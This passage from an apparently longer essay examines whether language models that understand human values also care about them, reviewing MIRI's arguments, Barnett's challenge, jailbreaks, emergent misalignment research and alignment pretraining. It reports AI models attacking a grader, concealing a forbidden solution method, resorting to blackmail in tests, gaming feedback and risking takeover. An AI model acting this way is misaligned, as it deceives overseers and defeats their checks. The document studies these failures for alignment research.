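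Davidad and the opponent also disagree about what to infer from slow progress in morality. The opponent argues that if morality were like calculating integrals, people would by now have a standard definition and classes of solved problems. Davidad replies that mathematicians could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and counts the rule of law and the protection of animals among morality's early solutions. The opponent thinks these have too many exceptions to qualify.

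Davidad predicts that the classic moral dilemmas will have largely dissolved by 2032. The opponent would accept solutions to a few of them as evidence, provided that they did not become common knowledge through mass "LLM psychosis", with people just absorbing them from chatbots. That condition could be hard to check. A concept becomes natural in Wentworth's sense when enough influential agents use it, because everyone else then needs it to predict what those agents will do. If enough people ask the same few models moral questions, those models' concept of good could spread until it became natural in this sense, whether or not a natural concept of good existed beforehand.

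## Understanding values, identifying them and caring about them

A network may have a good concept of what people value but use it only to predict their behavior. How much the concept helps with alignment depends on what the network or its developers can do with it.

Understanding values means being able to predict and describe what people value. Identifying values means having a function that people can use to tell whether a described outcome is good or bad. A system cares about values if they govern which actions it chooses, in new situations as well as in training, and caring in this sense doesn't require feelings.

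### Four test cases

An anthropologist who knows which foods a community considers unclean understands the taboo. If she answers questions truthfully, visitors have value identification, because they can ask her about any dish before they serve it. They lose it if she stops answering, even though she still understands the taboo. Either way, she doesn't care about the taboo herself.

A swindler may understand what a lonely widow values better than her friends do. But he won't describe her values honestly, so nobody else can use his knowledge to tell what would be good for her. He also relies on her values in everything he does, because he uses them to work out which story she will believe, so caring has to mean more than letting a concept influence one's actions. Someone who cared about her would drop the plan on discovering that it would ruin her, but the swindler would go ahead.

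A model that answers moral questions correctly understands human values. Its developers can also use its answers to identify those values, as far as the answers are reliable on the outcomes they need to judge. But the questions test only what the model says. A model that says lying is wrong may not care about honesty, and may still lie when a lie would help it finish a task.

A model needs a good concept of cruelty to write a convincing poisoner for a thriller, and that concept affects its choice of words. This doesn't show that the model is cruel, just as writing a murder mystery doesn't show that a novelist is a murderer. Similarly, a model that behaves as a scrupulous assistant could be playing another part well. *Alignment By Default?* (2026), a Cosmos Institute essay that shares its title with Wentworth's post, considers the objection that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain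 isn't necessarily a saint.

### What caring would mean in a network

A language model outputs only probabilities for what comes next. These are predictions when developers score them against existing text, and actions when software runs a command generated from them. So looking for a part of the network that acts instead of predicting can't show whether the model cares about a value.

A network's behavior depends on what it ranks its options by. Suppose two models can each give a customer a frank answer or a flattering one. Both score the frank answer 0.9 for honesty and the flattering one 0.3, and both predict that the customer will rate them 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. Both models can identify the frank answer as more honest, but a model that ranks answers by honesty will give it, while one that ranks them by predicted rating will give the flattering answer. If the frank answer would also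 get the better rating, both models would give it, so only cases where honesty and ratings conflict can distinguish them.

Some evidence suggests that concepts learned from text can affect a model's choices. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions, and traced them largely to pretraining. The model resorted to blackmail more often in a safety test when researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, and it cut corners when they weakened the "calm" pattern. A concept of honesty could presumably influence behaviour in the same way, but it would have to compete with all the other influences on that behaviour.

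Some people say that language models merely predict human preferences and have none of their own. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant asked how anyone could know this. The question is fair, because knowing that developers pretrain models to predict text isn't enough to establish what mechanisms the training produces. It applies equally to anyone who is sure that a well-behaved model cares about human values.

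### The genie argument

Rob Bensinger made the classic case for treating caring as a separate problem in 2013, under the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed their views. Bensinger was responding to Richard Loosemore, who thought the usual disaster stories contradicted themselves. In one, people tell an AI to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that an AI confused enough to interpret the instruction this way would be too confused about most other things to ever become powerful.

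Bensinger's answer has six premises:

1. A superintelligent AI will understand what its makers meant, probably better than they do.
2. An AI acts on its own goals, and understanding people's wishes doesn't make those wishes its goals.
3. The AI's goals come from the program its makers start with, which is far less intelligent than the system it grows into.
4. The makers must therefore specify the goals using their own incomplete understanding of human values. They can't just write "do what we mean", because they would have to turn that into code before the AI was clever enough to interpret it.
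5. The AI judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has, so discovering its makers' mistake gives it no reason to correct it.
6. A small mistake in the goals of a superintelligent AI is enough for disaster.

The makers therefore have to solve the problem themselves before the AI can solve it for them. Loosemore's point about understanding is not an objection, because the first premise already includes it. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion of Loosemore's criticism, Yudkowsky expects the AI in the dopamine story to listen to people's protests and understand that its programmers now see its goal as a mistake. He expects it to carry on anyway, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers intended.

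The second premise is hard to deny. People know that natural selection favoured sex because it led to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. The third and fourth premises are weaker than they were in 2013. They assume that programmers have to fix an AI's goals before it understands anything, but a language model has learned a great deal about honesty before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Developers can now describe what they want in English to a system that has learned the words. Bensinger anticipated part of this, warning that even if an AI understood its instructions, the "do" in "do what you're told" would leave dangerous room for error. Carlsmith rejects the sixth premise for systems that don't optimise to extremes.

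In 2023 Bensinger said that some of the essay's points seemed false or confusingly written, including the suggestion that programmers could write out an AI's goals by hand. He would still have endorsed the claim that an early general AI won't share its makers' values by default, even if it understands them.

### Barnett's challenge

By 2023, GPT-4 was giving sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. Some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong about how hard alignment is. MIRI's defenders replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this reply was incomplete.

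Matthew Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and that GPT-4 might not care about them. But he argued that MIRI had also presented value identification as hard, and that language models were close to doing it about as well as an ordinary person. In his view, identification differs from understanding in that people can access the AI's knowledge of values. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 would answer anyone who asked which outcomes were good. Barnett expected later models to do this for images and other kinds of input.

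Barnett's historical evidence included a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things he cared about. In an older essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. Both stories seem to be about requests that leave out some of what the person wants. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at tasks like filling a cauldron.

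Value identification is also useful in training. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the outputs of the model they are training. A reward model with good moral judgement would give better scores. Barnett acknowledged that developers would still have to make the trained model pursue what the reward model scores highly, and that a human-level standard might fail in strange ways under extreme optimisation.

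### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said that getting something into an AI's preferences is "different from getting it into the AI's predictive model", and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but is impossible for other reasons.

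According to Yudkowsky, the complexity of human values matters because it makes an unreliable process riskier. As a rough illustration, suppose that human values have ten independent parts and that training has a 90% chance of instilling each one correctly. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An AI's ability to describe all ten parts perfectly doesn't improve these odds unless its knowledge makes the parts easier to instil.

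Barnett's supporters think it does make them easier. One participant, with Barnett's approval, summarised the position as saying that there is now a very short way to specify roughly human values, by running GPT and asking it what's good. If a single concept covers all ten parts, training has to attach the AI's behaviour only to that concept, rather than to each part separately.

Another participant pointed out that a better model of the world makes wrong goals easier to specify too. Suppose a network, given what it already knows, needs 20 bits to pick out human values and 15 to pick out "whatever raters approve of". If training favours simpler goals, and each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the wrong goal is 2^5 = 32 times as likely. A better world model might reduce these to 10 and 5 bits, but the wrong goal would still be 32 times as likely. Shared concepts therefore help only if they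 save more bits on the right goal than on its rivals.

Soares replied that he saw little relevance in GPT's ability to answer moral questions. He recalled telling researchers at an AI company, around the start of 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other kinds. He thought the hard part of choosing a goal was finding one that would still be good after a powerful system had optimised for it, and that a model could answer everyday dilemmas without being able to do this. In any case, he guessed that being able to aim an AI at any chosen goal was at least 80% of the problem.

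Barnett asked Soares to name something that people could do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that the next generation of models would come up with an indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Soares admitted that this test was only loosely connected to the ability he had in mind. Most decent and thoughtful people would probably fail it too, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4's moral judgement was worse than theirs.

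Bensinger asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI about values when they could already consult a person. A supporter of Barnett's position replied that a person is too slow to advise a powerful AI on every decision and can't take in everything the AI knows, whereas a language model built into the system could do both. This seems right, and it is why reward models are useful, but it doesn't explain why the AI would follow the advice.

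Bensinger also argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI with a mistaken view of chemistry will make bad predictions in many areas, so training will tend to correct it. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that making diamonds for now will get it what it wants, can do as well in training as one that values diamonds. Another participant objected that training penalises whatever developers choose to penalise, including bad conduct. Someone who learns never to lie, for example, can then learn from further feedback that lying to Nazis is all right. Both are partly right, since developers can penalise any bad conduct they recognise, but this doesn't penalise bad motives that produce good conduct.

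### What the dispute was about

Yudkowsky and Soares first took Barnett to be claiming that MIRI had expected AI to have trouble understanding people. He had expressly said he was not claiming this, but much of the argument was about it. The two sides also used the term "value specification" differently, which added to the confusion. MIRI used it to mean choosing the right goal and getting it into an AI, while Barnett used it to mean writing down a function that evaluates outcomes. Bensinger conceded that MIRI's use of the term had probably been needlessly confusing.

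They also had different standards. Barnett quoted a passage, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, about a function that would take a purely physical description of the universe and return people's true values "in all its glory". According to the passage, such a function would probably solve the whole problem, and nobody had yet proposed one that survived criticism. GPT-4 fell far short of that standard, but Barnett doubted that survival requires anything so perfect, and noted that Yudkowsky had said he was not asking for perfection.

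Barnett seems right that a reader of MIRI's stories about brooms and wishes would have expected language models to have more trouble with common sense than they did. Yudkowsky admitted that MIRI hadn't foreseen GPT-4. But MIRI's technical papers support its account of its own views. Soares warns in the abstract of his paper on value learning that an AI could be clever enough to understand what its designers want and still not do it.

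The substantive disagreement is about how much a good judge of outcomes would help. If Soares is right that aiming an AI at anything is 80% of the problem, even a perfect judge would leave most of the problem unsolved. But if training can easily attach behaviour to the concept behind the judge's answers, part of that 80% becomes easier too. GPT-4's answers to moral questions can't settle this. One defender of MIRI's view argued that an AI much like Wentworth's quantum-field AI could give the same answers without having any concept of value that developers could aim it at.

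Another participant, who sympathised with MIRI, took a more moderate position. This person thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem is to make powerful AIs care robustly, without competing aims, in new situations and under much more optimisation. The participant would have become more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks without separate input or output filters.

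### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In February 2026, Andréoletti argued in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* that jailbreaks are what one would expect if models hadn't taken on the goals their developers wanted. Andréoletti thinks models that "seem to know the rule and break it anyway" don't fit the alternative explanation, that a jailbreak is a failure of robustness in which an unusual input confuses a model with the right goals.

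The strength of this evidence depends on whether the model recognises what it is doing. A nurse who is tricked into reading out a patient's records to a caller posing as a doctor may care a great deal about privacy, but if the nurse knows the caller is an impostor, they care less about privacy, or more about something else. Researchers could show a jailbroken model's conversation to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the reply breaks the rules. If the copy answers yes, the model has the knowledge to identify the violation, but the original may have failed to apply it at the time, as people sometimes do when someone rushes them.

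A comment on Andréoletti's essay says that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect. It says we should ask how perfect alignment needs to be. It also asks how a model shifts into a misaligned persona, how bad that persona is and how long it lasts, and cites a mathematical argument that developers can make jailbreaks harder but never eliminate them.

Andréoletti answered that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. On this view, alignment by default predicts that developers can easily train a well-behaved persona, and that they can easily make it dominate even when people try to dislodge it. Andréoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second prediction and weak evidence against the first. That seems about right. If the right input can dislodge a persona, its values govern the model's actions only in some situations, which falls short of caring as defined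 here.

Garriga-Alonso treats jailbreaks mainly as a way for bad people to misuse models, and doesn't think misuse is so bad. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a model will turn on its users unprompted, but a less convincing defence of the claim that models have learned to be good, since a good person also refuses to help with someone else's crime.

Some failures happen without anyone attacking the model. In April 2026, Anthropic described a new model, Mythos, which the Cosmos Institute essay calls the company's most aligned at the time. The essay lists several troubling incidents from Anthropic's report. When a model grading its code rejected a submission, Mythos tried to attack the grader. In rare cases, it got an answer by a prohibited method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection.

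The second solution is better evidence than most jailbreaks. A model that hides its use of a forbidden method must represent, in some form, that the method is forbidden. That representation affects what the model does, much as the widow's values affect what the swindler does. But these cases were rare, and they show only that success at the task sometimes outweighed the rule, not that the model is indifferent to rules in general.

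A study of strategic games from March 2026, also described in the essay, suggests another gap between what models know about people and how the models behave. Researchers compared pretrained models with post-trained versions of them. In games with several rounds, where people reward and punish one another, the pretrained models were better at predicting what people did, by a ratio of nearly ten to one. In single-round games, where people play closer to the theoretical ideal, the post-trained models predicted better. Post-training seems to pull models towards tidier conduct than people show, so it can improve a model's behaviour while making its understanding of people somewhat worse.

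### The same gap in people

People also state norms and break them. The Cosmos Institute essay points out that models often fail in the same ways as overworked and poorly supervised students, consultants and employees, for example by overselling unfinished work or not mentioning problems. It argues that models learn the whole range of human conduct from text, including how people behave under pressure. If so, some familiar remedies should help, such as clearer instructions, better review and rewards for honestly reporting partial failure.

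This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that a model cares about nothing because it has broken a few rules. An accountant who once padded an expense claim can still understand honesty and care about it. Likewise, a model that sometimes violates a norm may still care about it to some degree.

But similar behaviour can have different causes. A consultant who oversells a report may be afraid of losing her job, and may stop once someone reassures her. A model could oversell its work because its training rewarded reports that looked finished, in which case reassurance might not change its behaviour. The finding about the "desperate" pattern somewhat supports the human explanation, but only for the behaviours Anthropic tested.

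The essay goes further and suggests that a system whose skill consists in using human norms may be unable to be indifferent to them. This doesn't follow, because a model that predicts human writing has to continue a con man's letter as fluently as an honest one, and it uses the same skill for both. The essay names two results that would count against its view. One is that pretrained models show no tendency towards human behaviour when the framing of a prompt changes, and the other is that post-training works just as well on an agent that never learned from human material. These results would test whether pretraining contributes to good behaviour, but not whether a model's values hold when they conflict with another of its goals.

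The comparison is also less comforting for more powerful systems. Societies cope with people who cut corners because colleagues, auditors and courts can usually catch them, and because one person can do only limited damage. Bensinger wrote in 2013 that most humans, given unlimited power, would cause harm without intending to. An AI with an ordinary person's mixture of principle and weakness might therefore be dangerous if it had great power, even if it were tolerable as an assistant.

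## Whether training makes a model act on a concept it already has

Pretraining exposes a model to the word "honest" in novels, court reports and family quarrels, but the model uses the concept only to predict text. Optimists expect post-training to make the model act on the concept its trainers have in mind, because the model has already learned it.

### The mechanism in Alignment By Default

*Alignment By Default* describes a hopeful case in which feedback is too noisy to teach a system its raters' habits, such as favouring answers that sound right. Training may then settle on the concept of human values that the model already has, because using it is simpler than building a detailed model of the raters. The system would use human values to approximate the ratings, although the developers had meant the ratings to approximate human values.

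A rough calculation shows when this could work. Suppose a model of the raters' habits takes 200 more bits to specify than human values do, and each extra bit halves the chance that training settles on it. Suppose also that in 5% of comparisons the raters predictably prefer a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know". In those cases, a learner that predicts from human values gives the raters' choice a probability of 10%, while one that predicts from their habits gives it 90%. Each case therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the habits by nine, or log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. After 200 / 3.17 ≈ 63 such cases, or about 1,260 comparisons in all, the raters' habits become the better explanation.

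Random mistakes don't have this effect. If raters press the wrong button at random one time in ten, no rule predicts when they will do it, so a more detailed model of the raters won't predict their ratings any better. The mechanism can therefore work despite a lot of carelessness, but not if there is much consistent bias.

Wentworth expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data reveals the difference. He thinks developers might still succeed by trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seem to do roughly what people want. But the developers' impression of a system is also a proxy, and this process favours systems that appear to work. Wentworth calls that deception, even if the system has no intent to deceive, and expects it to be the main way the approach fails. He gave this step only a 10–20% chance of success.

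Developers now collect far more feedback than the calculation allows for. One academic experiment, described below, used 270,000 comparisons, and 5% of those is 13,500. Real training doesn't weigh evidence as neatly as an ideal learner would, and a good model of the raters might take far more than 200 bits. Still, more data and more capable models should make it harder to prevent a system from learning what mistakes its raters make.

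### What a model learns first

Carlsmith gives another reason to expect training to use existing concepts. A model has a concept of honesty long before it has anything like settled motives, so the concept can shape those motives as they form.

The way gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, works gives some reason to expect training to make a model act on a concept it already has. Each step makes the small change to the weights that most improves the score on the current examples. If the model already has a concept of honesty, letting that concept influence its answers slightly more can improve the score immediately. A motive that needs an entirely new concept may not improve the score until the model has learned much of that concept.

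The order of learning also matters for one kind of deception, in which a model with a long-term goal that differs from its trainers' behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Such a model must know what its trainers want, know that it is in training, and care enough about the distant future to wait. Pretraining seems unlikely to produce long-term goals, because it never rewards a model for making one prediction worse to improve a later one. If the model understands what its trainers want before it has such a goal, training can make what they want its goal, and it then has no reason to deceive them in this way.

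If a model's goal is honesty as it understands it, and that understanding is slightly wrong, the model can't fake honesty, because it has no more accurate idea to compare with its own. When the mistake lowers the model's score, training tends to correct it. By contrast, a model that already wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could start pretending to share its trainers' goals as soon as it understood them.

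Human writing is also full of people telling examiners, bosses and customers what they want to hear. By the end of pretraining, a model probably has a good concept of "what the person marking this would like", as well as a concept of honesty. Because the model learns both concepts early, learning about honesty early doesn't favour honesty over pleasing the marker.

Carlsmith also argues that fairly basic training has made current models behave well, and that this behaviour carries over reasonably well to new situations. He objects that people who worry about alignment count strange incidents as evidence against it but don't count the absence of more incidents as evidence for it. When models deceive people or resist being shut down, he says, they mostly do so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, being helpful or playing a different persona. If so, training does seem to make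 models act on human concepts, though not always the ones developers intended. Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look alien if people really understood them.

### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with natural selection. Over many generations, selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors pass on their genes, and it produced people who want sweet food, sex, affection and the respect of their neighbours. In the environment where these wants evolved, satisfying them usually led to surviving children.

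Then the environment changed, largely because people became clever enough to change it. They now make calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. When biologists worked out what selection had favoured, hardly anyone concluded that they ought to want it.

Pessimists infer that rewarding a system for one thing, however relentlessly, produces a system that wants other things that went along with it during training. Nobody can see the difference while the system stays in familiar conditions. An AI rewarded for honest and helpful answers might similarly acquire drives that happened to earn high ratings. Once it was powerful enough, it would satisfy those drives more directly, whether or not that involved being honest or helpful, much as people use sweeteners to taste sweetness without the calories and contraception to have sex without reproducing.

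Carlsmith's point about timing is a reply to this. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could make them pursue, so it instead shaped them to respond to cues their brains could detect, such as sweetness. AI training also directly adjusts the weights that produce behaviour, whereas selection could only change genes, which build a brain that then learns much for itself.

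A pessimist could reply that people have long had a concept quite close to fitness. The idea of having many healthy descendants is presumably very old, and in most circumstances acting on it would lead to nearly the same behaviour as pursuing fitness. Selection did make many people want children, but they also want other things, and they often have fewer children for the sake of a career or a quiet life. This seems a strong reason not to expect one available concept to govern everything a system does, but a weaker reason to think that the concept will have no influence on the system after training.

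### Learning values with human-like concepts

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) was an early test of whether human-like representations make values easier to learn. One group of people scored 50 short descriptions of actions on ten qualities, including honesty, fairness and compassion, and another group judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from a range of language models, now long out of date, and gave each model's judgements to a simple learning program.

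The program predicts the score of a new action from the actions whose scores it has learned:

predicted score = k × K⁻¹ × y

Here k lists the new action's similarity to each scored action, K is the table of similarities among the scored actions, and y lists their scores. If the scored actions have nothing in common with one another, the prediction is the sum of their scores, each multiplied by that action's similarity to the new action.

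Suppose the program has morality scores of 10 for stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and 60 for paying for a coffee, and has to predict the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. A person might rate the refusal's similarity to the theft at 0.8 and to paying for the coffee at 0.2, which gives a prediction of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. A model that relied mainly on the word "pay" might reverse the similarities and predict 50.

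In each run, the program learned from feedback on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. It chose better when the language model's similarity judgements were closer to people's, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. There was no significant effect for how difficult an action is. The program chose immoral actions about 18 times in 1,000 when it used the human similarity judgements, and 438 times in 1,000 when Wynn and colleagues had it judge similarity by the length of the descriptions instead.

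This is good evidence that human-like concepts help a system work out what people value from few examples. It doesn't show that a network would adopt those values, because the program was built to maximise the scores people gave and had no competing concept or motive.

### Emergent misalignment

More direct evidence came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models (trained them further) on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). In each one, the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. They recommended crimes, praised dictators and declared that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

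The models didn't do this consistently. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, both now far behind the leading systems.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the problem, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The insecure code was almost the same as in the original experiment, so the apparent intention behind it must have made the difference. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and it misbehaved elsewhere only when the trigger was present.

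One explanation is that pretraining had already linked many kinds of harmful behaviour through a general concept, something like "an assistant that means harm". Sneaking flaws into someone's code is a good example of this concept, so training could easily fit the data by strengthening it, which also produced the other harmful behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Emergent Misalignment* that the researchers surveyed colleagues who didn't know the results, and that these colleagues found them highly surprising.

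### Whether one concept carries the effect

If emergent misalignment works through a general concept, models trained on different kinds of bad examples should change in similar ways internally. Soligo and colleagues found this in 2025. They took several misaligned models and extracted from each a direction in activation space that could induce or reduce misalignment. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

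Nadaf looked for such a structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and summarised the differences for each subject with four directions. The directions for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

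Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is fairly strong evidence that the fine-tuning worked through something the model already had. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented the model from learning anything from that kind of example. The original model had also been through post-training, which might have created the directions.

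Another of Nadaf's results fits poorly with the original finding. Versions of this model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for versions fine-tuned on the same code presented as educational. The educational framing was supposed to prevent the problem. The first step of training did push the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the code was not presented as educational, but that difference was gone from its behaviour by the end of training.

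In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a single direction. They compared directions from copies of the same model trained on different data, including data they had rewritten in another format.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
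| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If both directions represented the same concept of bad behaviour, removing the second one shouldn't have raised the rate.

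Li and colleagues also found that they could predict which questions would produce bad answers from how close each question was to the training data in the model's representations before fine-tuning. Answers to closer questions tended to be worse, with an average correlation of −0.73 between a question's distance from the training data and a score for how evil the answer was. Models that they had only told to act evil showed no such overall pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data rather than the adoption of an evil persona.

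The results rule out the simplest explanation, that all harmful training activates the same concept and has the same effect in every context. But Li and colleagues' explanation still depends on the model's existing representations, which determine which new questions resemble the ones it was trained on. These representations seem to group questions by the kind of request as well as by the harm involved.

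This also makes the disagreement with Nadaf smaller than it looks. Nadaf's separately fine-tuned models had all learned from bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions among models of that kind. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a partial overlap too. It compared the five attention heads (parts of a network that carry information between words) that contributed most in each of three fine-tuned models, and three of the five were the same in every model. The models all started as copies of one network, though, so some overlap is expected.

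### Good news or bad news

Yudkowsky called emergent misalignment "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it to suggest that the model had a central distinction between good and evil, and that fine-tuning had pushed it to the evil side. An AI might instead have learned to write secure code and to give political answers that please users as separate behaviours, so that training one didn't affect the other. If good behaviours are linked, developers can train the parts of a model they can see and also influence parts they can't.

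He expected this to keep AI systems useful for longer before they become dangerous, perhaps long enough to help with biotechnology, but not to change the eventual outcome. He thought the tangle reflected how poorly organised current models are, and compared them to someone who has memorised a million routes through a town instead of forming a map of it. He expected a more capable system to separate its knowledge of facts from its preferences, which would break the connections that developers relied on. He also saw a drawback even for current systems. If developers train an AI not to improve itself and it later does so anyway, it might turn bad in general, like a rebellious teenager.

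Alex Turner of Google DeepMind considered the result bad news. He had already expected good behaviour to generalise well, so the new information for him was that a small amount of bad data could do unexpected damage. He added that if this means pretraining determines more of a model's final values, those values will be harder to correct.

In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares later called the result a positive but minor update. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* argues that whatever the model has learned to treat as "good" is probably not real goodness. It may, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They mention a Llama 2 model that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They also doubt that a superintelligence forcefully pursuing such a concept of good would produce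 a good world.

Their other objection is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Light training makes a model profess either virtue or vice, depending on the direction of the training. They think the important question is what determines which one the model professes, and that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one chosen concept and no other.

The experiments support this second objection quite well. A few thousand examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour, though most of its answers stayed normal. The change is also easy to undo. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained misaligned models further on good answers of a single kind, such as finance tutoring. In most cases this brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, even when the misalignment had come from a different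 task. That is reassuring for developers who control the last stage of training. But if a little training can either restore or remove good behaviour, we can't learn much from either change about what will govern the model under pressure.

### Starting in pretraining

If late changes are so easy to reverse, developers might do better to influence a model earlier. Some evidence suggests that what a model learns in pretraining affects how it generalizes from later training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had only been pretrained with related models that had become misaligned through fine-tuning. Questions that drew more harmful answers from the pretrained models also tended to draw more from the misaligned ones, but the correlation was only about 0.3. The activations that a question produced before fine-tuning accounted for 20–50%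 of the variation in scores afterwards. The fine-tuning data presumably explain much of the rest.

Askin and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial language so that they could control its pretraining. Every task had two possible answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. After normal alignment training, they fine-tuned the network to give misaligned answers in one narrow area and measured how far the change spread to others. On the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining increased from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The experiment isolates the effect of pretraining, but the network had no concept of harm, so we can't tell from it whether a moral concept would behave the same way.

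The most ambitious test so far used ordinary language. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

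Tice and colleagues then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions. In one example, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the main set of questions, but not those in a second set, which the researchers held back to test whether the effect carried over.

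| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary text therefore had almost no preference, and training on the stories of good behaviour gave it a strong one. This preference carried over to the held-back questions, which suggests the model had learned something more general than what to do in particular plots.

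The difference also remained after post-training, which was the same for all the models and included the 270,000 comparisons mentioned above. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training data included stories about well-behaved AI. Developers may not need to include the stories from the start of pretraining. In a test without that prompt, adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining led to misaligned choices 15% of the time after post-training, compared with 13% when they were present throughout.

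After post-training, the model that had been trained on extra stories of AI behaving badly made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. This fits the optimistic argument, because trainers have something definite to train against when a model has a clear concept of betrayal.

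The experiment had models choose between two options, which shows only how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. The models were too weak for tests that required carrying out a plan, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each version. Training on text about well-behaved AI did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. So pretraining can give a model a better starting point and still leave it vulnerable to a small amount of harmful training later.

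### Learning how the grading works

Models may also be learning how the feedback process works, which Wentworth hoped they would miss. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training from human feedback at OpenAI, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that one of his main worries is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

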